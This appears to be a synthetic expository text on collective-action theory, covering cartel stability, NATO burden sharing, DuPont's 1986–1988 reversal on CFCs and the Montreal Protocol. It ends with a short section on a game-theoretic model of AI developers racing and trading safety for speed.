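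Cheating mattered less than Stigler thought. It ended some cartels, but the most common causes of failure were the entry of new competitors and disputes over how to adjust the agreement when conditions changed. Successful cartels monitored their members through joint sales agencies or regular reports, and avoided expensive price wars where they could. Bargaining sometimes became easier as a cartel gained experience, but the danger from outsiders grew the longer prices stayed high. Saudi Arabia faced both cheating inside OPEC and expansion outside it, and punishing members could not have stopped oil production in the North Sea.

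Levenstein and Suslow found no simple answer to whether a dominant member helps a cartel. A large member can cut its own output when demand is weak, as Saudi Arabia did, or enforce the agreement against others. But it can be hard to discipline if it breaks the agreement, because the rest of the industry is too small to hurt it.

### Benefits nobody measured and groups nobody recorded

A researcher can tell whether a member carries more than its share only by knowing its share of the benefit, which none of the NATO studies measured directly. The United States' 71 percent of the spending in 1964 was more than its share if it received 60 percent of the benefit of deterrence, but less if it received 80 percent. Hildebrandt (1990), in *Measuring the Burden of Alliance Activities*, proposed counting only the part of each member's contribution that spills over to its allies. This is closer to what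 the theory requires, but researchers still have to estimate the size of that spillover, such as how much of an aircraft carrier's value goes to Norway.

Members may also contribute in ways that defence budgets leave out. Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, argues that if European allies appear to free ride today, it is because they agreed during the Cold War not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for American protection. The United States wanted that restraint, so it arguably counts as a contribution to the alliance.

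One way to avoid this problem is to study how allies respond to requests for specific contributions. Elias (2017), in *The likelihood of local allies free-riding*, collected 144 American requests to local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The allies free rode 45 percent of the time, and their choice depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although these governments were fighting for survival with foreign troops on their soil, a very different situation from Denmark's in 1964.

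Groups missing from the records are harder to deal with. Researchers can study NATO's budget because its members managed to form the alliance, but an alliance abandoned after its first meeting has no budget to study. Suppose that 30 of 100 groups with a dominant member obtain their collective good, compared with 10 of 100 groups without a dominant member. A researcher who finds only the 40 successes will see a dominant member in three quarters of them, and may never learn that 70 of the 100 groups with a dominant member failed.

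Records of cartels have a similar problem, because many cartels operate in secret and some samples contain only those that prosecutors caught. If investigators have a 10 percent chance of discovering a cartel in each year of its life, they will find 10 percent of those that last one year and 41 percent of those that last five. The average duration in such a sample would then be too long, though it could also be too short if nobody discovers the best-run cartels.

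## DuPont's 1986 decision to accept limits on CFCs

Budgets and output figures rarely show why a large actor decided to contribute. DuPont's reasons are easier to examine because the American chemical company published them at the time and its managers later discussed them with researchers. For more than ten years, DuPont opposed regulation of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were among its best-known products. In September 1986 it announced its support for a worldwide limit, and eighteen months later it promised to stop making CFCs.

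### The chemicals and their producers

CFCs are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Researchers at General Motors discovered them in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them for decades under the name Freon. They are cheap, nontoxic and don't burn, so manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronic circuits.

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise to the stratosphere, break down and release chlorine. The chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules. The ozone layer, roughly 15 to 25 miles up, blocks ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* estimated that each 1 percent loss of ozone could raise skin cancer rates by 5 to 7 percent. Preserving the layer is a collective good because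 it shields everyone, whether or not they gave up aerosols.

In 1988, DuPont sold about $600 million of CFCs, roughly a quarter of the world's supply. The whole market was worth $2.7 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, and Allied-Signal was the second-largest American producer. The main European producers included ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Montedison in Italy. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* also names Akzo, Daikin, ISC Chemicals, Pennwalt and Solvay among the producers that agreed to share safety tests on a possible substitute.

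Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, counted fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers. CFCs cost a lot to transport relative to their price, so companies made them near large markets. DuPont had more than half of American capacity in the mid-1970s, which gave it a cost advantage over its rivals. But CFCs made up only about 2 percent of its total sales.

### Opposition and the search for substitutes

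DuPont responded to Molina and Rowland by asking for time. It joined other producers in putting $3 million to $5 million into university research, and urged Congress to wait two or three years for the results. Its spokesmen warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. DuPont also promised, in newspaper advertisements and before Congress, to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

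Customers acted before regulators. In 1975, Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would give up CFC aerosols. Other companies followed, putting as much as 25 percent of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States banned nonessential CFC aerosols in 1978, and according to a Clinton White House account, several other countries did the same. But ICI and Atochem could keep selling CFCs for aerosols because their governments rejected the American approach. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont and other American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. The ban also left them with too many factories, and the price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation, did not rise for more than a decade.

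DuPont had meanwhile been looking for substitutes. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* puts its spending at about $70 million in the second half of the 1970s, although other figures are as low as $3 million to $4 million a year. In 1980, the company reported that several compounds were safe enough for the ozone layer and could replace CFCs in some but not all uses. One of them, CFC-22, was already in large-scale production, but using it more widely in refrigerators and air conditioners would require new equipment. Most customers had no reason to pay more for a substitute while ordinary CFCs were still on sale.

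In 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending its controls on CFCs beyond aerosols. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and industrial users, to resist the proposal. The pressure soon eased anyway, because the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from well over 10 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration had little sympathy for further controls. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

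### What DuPont conceded in September 1986

In 1985, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes had caused it. World production of CFCs was growing again because new demand for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had made up for the lost aerosol sales.

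In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began estimating how continued growth in CFC production would affect the ozone layer. Almost every scenario they tested led to significant ozone loss. DuPont's internal assessment was that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior management agreed.

In September, Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, sent out a statement that DuPont now considered it "prudent to limit world-wide emissions of CFCs" and supported a United Nations protocol to do so. The company had previously wanted new rules to wait until the science was settled.

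Glas conceded little beyond that principle. He did not say what the limit should be, or even propose the freeze that management had accepted internally. He did not offer to end production or close a plant, and he still saw no immediate hazard in current emissions. He also wrote of limiting emissions rather than production, and companies could reduce emissions somewhat by recovering CFCs from old equipment while still producing new CFCs.

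Glas also attached a condition, writing that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective" and that any further American regulation should be consistent with international agreements. He asked the EPA to develop its policy with an advisory committee that included producers and users. He added that substitutes could be available in volume in about five years, given incentives that neither the market nor regulators had yet provided.

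### The treaty and the phaseout pledge

The EPA and environmental groups wanted to eliminate CFCs within ten years, while DuPont officials preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut production by half over roughly the next decade. DuPont supported the agreement but still argued that the science justified a limit rather than an immediate reduction.

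On 22 February 1988, three senators challenged DuPont to honour its promise from the 1970s. Richard Heckert, by then the company's chairman, replied on 4 March. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, he repeated the promise but wrote that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

About ten days later, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended cutting production, and senior managers agreed in less than a week. On 24 March, Heckert wrote to the senators again to announce "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the most damaging CFCs. The table compares the company's three positions.

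| | September 1986 | 4 March 1988 | 24 March 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide limits | In favour, no figure given | Supports the treaty's 50% cut | Considers the treaty too weak |
| Ending production | No offer | Only if evidence shows a threat to health | Yes, but no date given |
| Other producers | Wants an international agreement | Treaty already signed | Asks them to adopt the same goal |

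### Profit from substitutes

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's economic interests strongly influenced the change. The two most common CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and large customers were getting substantial discounts. Substitutes would be difficult to make and require hundreds of millions of dollars in new plant. Few companies could afford that, so those that could would face less competition and earn higher margins.

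DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the two common CFCs. At those prices, it could lose 80 to 90 percent of its volume and still bring in the same revenue, though its costs would be higher. Refrigerator makers could probably absorb the increase, because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But nobody would pay it while cheaper CFCs were available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs.

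This argument also helps explain why DuPont did not back innovation and regulation when it could have in the early 1970s, a question raised in INSEAD's business school case study *DuPont's Choice* (2026). DuPont had less reason to do so then because CFCs were still a growing business in which its size gave it an advantage, and it had not yet identified the main substitutes.

DuPont's delay until 1986 is harder to explain. By 1980, CFCs were earning poor returns and the company had a list of possible substitutes, yet it opposed the EPA's proposal and then ended its research on them. If it had expected large profits from a ban, it would probably have kept developing the substitutes. DuPont revived the programme in 1986, but its largest reported spending came after the treaty. Falkner reports over $30 million for 1988 and over $45 million for 1989.

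Later evidence doesn't suggest that DuPont had a finished product, although European producers suspected it had secretly made a breakthrough. In March 1988, its best candidate for refrigeration, HFC-134a, still faced at least five years of safety tests. Steed told the Los Angeles Times that another promising compound, a solvent for the electronics industry, had turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont could reasonably expect to do better than most of its rivals, but it risked losing the market to a competitor if 134a also failed.

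Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN's environment programme, thought the industry supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced them. They had an obvious reason to deny any influence, but the original patents had expired decades earlier, so that does not explain a change of policy in 1986.

### The threat of American rules

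Another explanation is that DuPont feared rules that applied only in the United States. One such rule, the 1978 ban, had already reduced its aerosol sales while European companies kept theirs. By 1986, EPA officials were publicly calling for an immediate cut of 85 percent in CFC production, the amount they thought necessary to stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, Steed and the director of the Alliance believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted.

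A company in this position may support a worldwide limit even if it would lose money from one. Suppose, with invented figures, that DuPont's CFC business is worth 100 with no new rules, 80 under a worldwide limit and 40 under strict rules in the United States alone. If the chance of American rules is p, resisting all regulation is worth

100 − 60p

DuPont then does better under the worldwide limit if p is more than one third. If substitutes raised the value of a worldwide limit to 110, DuPont would prefer it no matter how small the threat. The company's opposition in the early 1980s, when the threat was low, fits the first case better. This comparison assumes that DuPont's support could bring about the worldwide limit, which would have been doubtful before governments began negotiating one.

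The 1986 statement also fits this explanation, since Glas asked for American regulation to follow international agreements. DuPont's support for the treaty depended on assurances from American officials that its terms would not give European producers a competitive advantage. In a 1987 memorandum, the Domestic Policy Council, a group of senior officials, told President Reagan that joining an international agreement would require domestic rules. DuPont would therefore still face regulation at home, but its foreign competitors would have to accept limits too.

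Some American officials shared DuPont's concern about acting alone. In March 1987, the Commerce Department prepared a list of questions that is now in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)* (2024). Its officials thought that new American restrictions would fail on their own, as those of the 1970s had, and might seriously harm American industry. They also asked whether the EPA would relax its rules if the treaty turned out weaker. The fear was therefore reasonable, although the government was too divided for strict American rules to be certain.

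### Science as a reason to wait and a reason to act

DuPont said it had followed the science. This explanation fits March 1988 better than September 1986. Heckert refused dramatic cuts on 4 March 1988 and promised a phaseout on 24 March, and the most important event in between was the panel's report. DuPont also calculated that the rate of ozone destruction would still more than double over the next century under the Montreal treaty.

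A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects of the decision that week. That could well be true, because managers had already considered the commercial side in 1986. They also knew that the panel's findings would lead governments to speed up their timetables, and that they could use an announcement to tell customers to prepare for the change. The findings therefore gave DuPont commercial and political reasons to act as well as environmental ones.

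In its 1986 statement, DuPont argued that scientific uncertainty had become a reason to limit CFC emissions. In the late 1970s, the company had treated that uncertainty as a reason to postpone regulation, because it expected answers fairly soon and CFC production was not growing. By 1986, production was growing and the company thought the main questions might take decades to resolve. This reasoning is sound, but it did not require any discovery about the ozone layer. Glas did not mention the Antarctic hole, and he cited measurements that showed no lasting change in global ozone over 20 years.

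The ozone hole probably mattered more through its effect on public opinion and regulators. Steed and McFarland were qualified scientists whose calculations were real work, and there is no sign that managers ordered them to reach a particular conclusion. Their results explain why DuPont found a limit acceptable. Competition mattered as much as chemistry in the company's preference for an international limit over a national one, although a national limit would certainly have done less for the ozone layer.

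### Company habits, reputation and lawsuits

DuPont's political habits may also have made the change easier. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became chairman in 1974, thought publicly resisting environmental laws was usually a mistake. He had a senior manager work with Congress and the EPA on the 1976 law that regulates toxic substances. In 1980, DuPont broke with the chemical industry's trade association to support a law that made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites. Shapiro had left by 1986, but the department that dealt with governments kept his approach.

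DuPont's conduct over two decades can be seen as a single business strategy in three phases. It defended CFCs until 1986, helped shape the treaty until 1988, and then sold substitutes while it continued to make CFCs for customers who needed them. Each phase made sense for shareholders at the time. But this account is almost too flexible, because DuPont could also have claimed to be serving its shareholders if it had held out until 1990 to get more use from its old plants.

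Reputation had a more visible influence in 1988. The senators' letter embarrassed a company that was proud of its environmental record. DuPont officials denied that the letter had affected their decision, but when they visited several senators to explain the new policy, they left out Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter. The decision also brought some personal satisfaction. Glas told his family about it, and his children thought it was fantastic (Abbotts (1990), in *Making of the Ozone Hole*).

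Fear of lawsuits is a plausible motive, but there is little evidence for it. DuPont had publicly promised to stop selling a product if it proved harmful, and that promise might have hurt the company in court once there was evidence of harm. But a person with skin cancer would have struggled to prove that thinner ozone had caused it, let alone which company's gas was responsible. Glas did not mention legal liability in 1986, and Maxwell and Briscoe do not discuss it as a motive. A company would be unlikely to disclose such a concern, so DuPont's silence does not rule it out.

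### Divisions among the companies

Falkner emphasises that interests within the industry differed. He credits DuPont with single-handedly breaking the companies' united opposition to international limits. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, and most industries that used CFCs took little part in the dispute before 1987. Large chemical companies could pay for research and build on their work from the 1970s, whereas smaller producers had less chance of competing in substitutes.

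Maxwell and Briscoe describe the outcome as a coalition of "the green and the greedy", in which environmental groups and the companies with most to gain wanted similar rules. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* goes further and accuses DuPont of using environmental improvements to encourage regulation that raised its rivals' costs. The rivals most at risk were small producers, especially in developing countries, that could not make the new chemicals. The large European companies could eventually profit from substitutes too, which makes it less likely that DuPont mainly aimed to hurt them.

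DuPont was also less isolated in 1986 than Falkner's description suggests. It had worked through the Alliance to win over the companies that bought CFCs, and Steed tried to persuade other chemical producers. DuPont published its September statement only after the Alliance had announced its change of position. In March 1988, by contrast, DuPont acted without its allies, and major users worried about getting CFCs for equipment worth billions of dollars.

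These divisions help explain how DuPont's change of position could influence the negotiations, since governments could no longer treat industry as uniformly opposed. They do less to explain why DuPont changed, because it was already the largest producer and one of the most technically capable in 1980, when it was organising the opposition.

### Greenpeace's charge of continued resistance

Greenpeace rejects the idea that DuPont had a change of heart in 1986. Its campaign paper *Du Pont* accuses the company of denying the problem, delaying action and then trying to dominate the market for replacements. Greenpeace argues that DuPont suspended its research on substitutes because the company knew the Reagan administration would not press for action, and that it campaigned against effective controls even after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

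DuPont's own documents support part of this charge. In 1987, the company told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". Heckert's letter of 4 March 1988 shows that the company was still resisting deeper cuts six months after the treaty. He also wrote that no measurement showed how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone, although scientists flying over Antarctica the previous autumn had found strong evidence that chlorine played a role in the ozone hole.

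But neither statement contradicts DuPont's 1986 concession. DuPont had accepted a worldwide limit on emissions, never a phaseout or American action ahead of other countries. The concession still mattered, though Greenpeace is right that resistance continued. By supporting a treaty, DuPont gave up its most useful argument, that governments should do nothing until the science was certain. Its prediction of substitutes within five years also weakened the argument that society could not manage without CFCs.

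Greenpeace's explanation for the suspended research is compatible with the company's. Heckert later wrote that the substitutes could not compete because they cost more. They could have competed if regulation had restricted CFCs, so the lack of political pressure and the lack of a market were largely the same problem. DuPont had contributed to that problem by helping to organise the lobbying against regulation.

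Greenpeace also quotes Glas as seeing "tremendous market potential", with 70 percent of the $3 billion in worldwide CFC sales about to disappear under regulation. This shows that DuPont hoped to profit from the change. But Glas was talking about regulation he already expected, and a manager who expects a ban will look for a way to profit from it whether or not he wanted it.

### DuPont as a privileged member

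If the collective good is the ozone layer, DuPont did not gain enough from protecting it to make the group privileged in Olson's sense, even though DuPont was the largest of its few members. People who avoid skin cancer do not pay chemical companies for that benefit. DuPont's employees and shareholders needed the ozone layer as much as anyone else, but their benefit was only a tiny share of the total.

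DuPont could not have provided the collective good alone. The EPA wanted to cut world CFC production by 85 percent. DuPont's share was about 25 percent, so closing all its plants would have cut production by only that much, even if nobody had replaced its output. Rivals would probably have replaced much of it, because American producers had spare capacity.

By the same figures, DuPont could have blocked the collective good. If every other producer had stopped and DuPont had continued as before, its 25 percent would still have exceeded the 15 percent that the EPA's target allowed. DuPont was therefore indispensable for a cut of that size, as long as governments left the decision to the companies. It was not the only one, since any producer with more than 15 percent of the market would have been in the same position. The other producers could in principle have achieved a smaller cut, such as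 halving production, without DuPont.

Olson's idea fits better if the good is a worldwide rule that creates a market for substitutes. Such a rule would benefit every large producer able to make them, including any that had done nothing to obtain it. Suppose the rule would add $100 million a year to these producers' profits, DuPont would receive a quarter of that, and a successful campaign for the rule would cost $5 million. DuPont's share of the benefit, 0.25, would be well above the 0.05 it needs to gain from paying for the whole campaign itself. Even if the campaign raised the chance of a rule by only 20 percentage points, DuPont's expected gain would cover the cost in a year. These figures are invented, but lobbying generally costs much less than giving up a product. In Olson's terms, DuPont may have been privileged as a lobbyist for limits, even though it would have gained far too little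 from protecting the ozone layer to do so alone.

*Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (Oye and Maxwell, 1994) draws a related distinction between two situations. In Olsonian situations, the benefits of regulation are spread thinly over many people. In Stiglerian situations, named after George Stigler, the regulated companies lobby for rules that benefit them, while the costs are spread widely. DuPont's position moved towards the Stiglerian type as substitutes became more practical, since buyers of refrigerators and cars would pay most of the extra cost in small amounts.

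DuPont's 1986 offer resembled an all-or-none contract more than a solo contribution. It would accept limits if its competitors did too, and it looked to governments to enforce the bargain. Critical-mass theory predicts such an offer when a contribution achieves little until others join in. If DuPont had given up its quarter of world production while rivals expanded, it would have lost a business and done little for the ozone layer.

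DuPont came closer to acting alone with its 1988 pledge, which it announced without waiting for other producers. One of its vice-presidents, Malloy, argued that if DuPont did not act, another producer would, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the credit. In many of the earlier examples, an actor that expects another to provide the good has a reason to wait. Public credit, a selective incentive in Olson's terms, can reverse that incentive because it goes mainly to whoever acts first.

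DuPont took little risk by going first, however. The treaty already committed the governments of its main rivals to deep cuts, and the pledge had no end date. A manager at ICI saw it as no great change, because it had long been clear that the most damaging CFCs would eventually disappear. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas gives the company's aim as a phaseout by the turn of the century, still through the Montreal treaty and with all nations taking part.

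## From DuPont's decision to a worldwide phaseout

DuPont's pledge could protect the ozone layer only if other producers stopped too, and nearly all of them eventually did. Governments had their own reasons to act, and the United States had the strongest, so the phaseout is not clear evidence that the other producers simply followed DuPont, the largest.

### What the United States would gain by acting alone

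EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) compares several ways of limiting CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used to fight fires. In one, the United States makes the cuts required by the Montreal treaty and no other country does anything. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2005) uses this comparison, and Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reproduces Barrett's figures. The table shows worldwide ozone losses, but the benefits and costs are for the United States only, in billions of 1985 dollars.

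| | No controls | United States alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| American benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| American costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |

If the United States acted alone, it would gain about 65 times what it paid, which easily satisfies Olson's condition. A government, unlike a chemical company, can add up the gains of everyone who avoids skin cancer and act on their behalf, so the privileged member was the United States rather than DuPont.

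But the United States was privileged only up to a point. Acting alone would mainly delay the ozone loss, because American cuts would matter less as other countries used more CFCs. By 2100, those cuts would reduce the loss by only one percentage point. The treaty would add $2,202 billion to American benefits at no extra American cost, so the United States also had good reason to persuade, pay or threaten other countries to take part.

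### How far to trust the estimate

Avoided deaths from skin cancer make up $1,324 billion of the $1,373 billion. The EPA valued each at $3 million, let that value rise with incomes, and discounted future benefits by 2 percent a year. On these assumptions, avoiding a death in 2075 is worth about 64 percent as much as avoiding one in 1985, but at a discount rate of 6 percent it is worth only about 2 percent as much. The least favourable case combines the 6 percent rate with a value of $2 million per life. In that case, acting alone brings the United States $19 billion in benefits at a cost of $5 billion, which is still worthwhile but by a much smaller margin.

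The estimate also assumes that world CFC use would keep growing until 2050 without controls, and that American costs would be the same whether or not other countries acted. The second assumption is doubtful, because chemical companies have less reason to develop a substitute they can sell in only one country. On the other hand, the EPA left out the pain of skin cancer, harm to the immune system and most damage to wildlife. It also left out the Ozone Trends Panel's findings.

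It is less clear that this kind of reasoning drove American policy. The final estimate appeared eleven months after the United States had signed the treaty, and the EPA included the case of acting alone "for comparison purposes only". According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), an earlier study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle a dispute within the administration by showing that the costs of doing nothing far outweighed the costs to industry. But that was an argument for controls, which could still be part of an international agreement. Responding to Sunstein, Daniel Magraw also questioned whether cost-benefit analysis was reliable enough for such comparisons.

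In practice, the United States did not act as if it were willing to pay alone. When it began to support international controls in 1983, it asked other countries to adopt the aerosol ban it already had, a proposal that would have cost Americans almost nothing. The estimate is good evidence that the country had enough at stake to act alone, but not that it would have done so.

### Who followed, and when

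| Actor | Position in 1987 | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| European Community | Proposes a freeze, then signs the treaty | Seeks an end to CFCs by 2000 at the London meeting of June 1990 |
| ICI (Britain) | Resists strict controls | By 1989, is racing DuPont to produce HFC-134a |
| Atochem (France) | Opposes the treaty until talks end | Sets up joint research on substitutes with Allied-Signal |
| Japan | Signs the treaty | Ratifies it in September 1988 |
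| China | Does not sign | Joins in June 1991 |
| India | Does not sign | Joins in June 1992 |

DuPont's statement of September 1986 did not persuade the Europeans. A year later the United States was proposing cuts of 95 percent and the European Community only a freeze, and they compromised on 50 percent in the treaty. Britain, France and Italy urged caution, and Sunstein attributes the British position to concern for ICI. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes ICI as obstructive even after the treaty was signed.

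The treaty changed companies' behaviour quickly. Falkner reports that thirteen CFC producers set up joint programmes in late 1987 and early 1988 to test the safety of substitutes. DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, so its promise can't explain why its rivals began to cooperate.

DuPont probably influenced ICI mainly as a commercial threat. In 1989, DuPont announced that it would start producing HFC-134a commercially by the end of 1990, several months before ICI was expected to. ICI was trying to persuade its customers and the British government to switch early to HFCs, which contain no chlorine. DuPont, Atochem and Montedison were also expanding production of HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do. By the early 1990s, European governments other than France were campaigning for an early end to some HCFCs, and the United States was no longer the one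 pushing for stricter controls. ICI had followed DuPont into a new market where each could profit at the other's expense, rather than agreeing to share the cost of a collective good.

The treaty's rules reflected the countries' unequal size. It could take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Any country or bloc with more than a third of consumption could therefore have kept it from taking effect. By July 1988, 37 countries had signed the treaty but only two had ratified it. It took effect in January 1989.

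China and India used few CFCs but expected to need more for refrigerators. They pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 percent of its CFCs. The original treaty let developing countries increase their use up to a set level for ten years before they had to make cuts, but neither country joined until the treaty's members had also agreed to help pay for the switch away from CFCs.

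### Four reasons to join

Developing substitutes is the part of this story most like an accelerating production function. A company may spend years on research and toxicity tests without replacing any CFCs. Once it has a safe compound and a factory, the next dollar achieves much more, and a solution that one user finds can often help others. According to Andersen and colleagues, a team of experts convened by the EPA estimated in 1987 that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. In an early economic assessment, UNEP, the UN's environment programme, warned that alternatives were improving so quickly that estimates based on existing knowledge might be too high. The treaty did cost less than expected, but that could be because companies had better ideas rather than because substitutes became cheaper as output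 grew.

A few groups of users could make a large difference too. The EPA estimated that quick action by five of these groups, including hospitals, solvent users and companies that serviced car air conditioners, would cut the cost to American society up to 2000 from $2.9 billion to $1.1 billion, even if everyone else was slow.

Deeper cuts, by contrast, brought diminishing benefits. The EPA estimated that a worldwide freeze on CFCs alone, the first step and the one the European Community had proposed, would bring the United States $3,314 billion, or 92 percent of the benefit of the strictest option it considered. The same collective good can therefore look accelerating if contributions are measured as money spent on substitutes, and decelerating if they are measured as cuts in CFCs. Cheap substitutes may explain why governments went on to eliminate CFCs even though, on these estimates, the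 last cuts added little.

Trade restrictions worked by making it expensive to stay out. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to restrict trade in products containing them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country would save 10 by staying out and that its exports of refrigerators and similar goods are worth 40 to it. If members refuse those goods, the country does better to join once they make up more than a quarter of its export market. The size of the members matters more than their number, since the United States alone might take the country past that point while twenty small states might not. This can produce tipping because each large market that joins raises the cost of staying out for the rest, not because it makes each contribution more productive.

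Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, credits much of the treaty's success to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement. Such sanctions can make a coalition stable because a member that leaves loses its markets. They were probably credible in this case because a member that refused foreign CFCs lost little and protected its own producers. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, was less confident that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate in a climate treaty.

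In 1990, the members also created a fund to cover the agreed extra costs of the transition for developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person. Sunstein puts its initial size at $400 million. Even in the EPA's least favourable case, other countries' participation was worth $17 billion to the United States, more than forty times the size of the fund, so the United States could have paid for all of it and still gained. China and India joined in the two years after the fund was created, which suggests that the money mattered to them. But trade restrictions were taking effect in the same years and may also have influenced them, since both countries exported manufactured goods.

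Worsening scientific findings gave everyone a reason to act at the same time. An international assessment in 1986 predicted large ozone losses if CFC use kept growing, and the Ozone Trends Panel's report followed in 1988. DuPont, ICI and their governments all read these reports, so the company that moved first may look like a leader even if it did not influence the other.

### The results, and what may explain them

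In London in 1990, governments agreed to end the production and use of CFCs by 2000, with more time for developing countries. In 2009, the treaty became the first that every country had ratified. By 2017, countries had phased out 99 percent of the substances it controlled, according to Andersen and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the phaseout. They expect atmospheric levels of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine to return to their pre-1980 level around the middle of this century. The HCFCs that replaced some CFCs have also begun to decline. The Climate Leadership Council's *Lessons for Climate Action* reports a first recorded drop of 0.75 percent.

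DuPont's willingness to sell substitutes may have helped governments reach agreement, but its products did not replace most CFCs in the long run. Only about 15 percent of the original CFC uses switched to HFCs, the kind of chemical that DuPont and ICI had raced to produce. In the other 85 percent, users moved to unrelated technologies or contained the chemicals better, or the use disappeared. Mexico's aerosol makers, for example, switched because the alternatives were much cheaper.

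Researchers disagree about how much the treaty itself achieved. Many countries cut their emissions earlier and by more than it required, which led some economists to conclude that the treaty only formalized cuts governments would have made anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* reaches the opposite conclusion by estimating how CFC production rose with income per person between 1976 and 1988, projecting that relationship forward, and comparing the result with the cuts in the treaty. The weakness of this method is that new science and cheaper substitutes would probably have changed the relationship even without a treaty.

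Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, is a useful comparison because governments added it to the same treaty in 1992, so the same countries dealt with it under the same institutions. Yet its phaseout almost completely stalled, according to E-International Relations, and became the subject of a major dispute from 2003. The United States, which had pressed for deep cuts in CFCs, wanted large exemptions for farmers who said they had no adequate replacement. This suggests that even a large and willing leader may depend on cheap substitutes.

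The number of countries alone doesn't determine whether they can cooperate either. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but found that three are too many for some problems and even 200 count as small for others. CFCs were made by a few companies, one country had an enormous stake in phasing them out, and replacements turned out to be affordable. Because all three conditions were present, we can't tell from this case whether DuPont's leadership would have brought in the others if replacements had remained expensive.

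## Mathematical models of AI races among a few developers

Models of AI races describe a harder case than the CFC phaseout, because a developer that takes more care falls behind its rivals. Most have only two or three players. The models' results follow from assumptions rather than observations of real developers.

### How much safety the leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

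In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. They call e enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. It has no reason to overtake as long as

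s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent.

The risk depends entirely on the leader's choice, and only the second team limits that choice. Safety is a collective good here because, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster affects all the teams equally. But only the winner gets the prize, so a leader that is too careful loses it to its closest rival.

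### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. They assumed capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. A high μ means differences in capability matter more than cutting corners.

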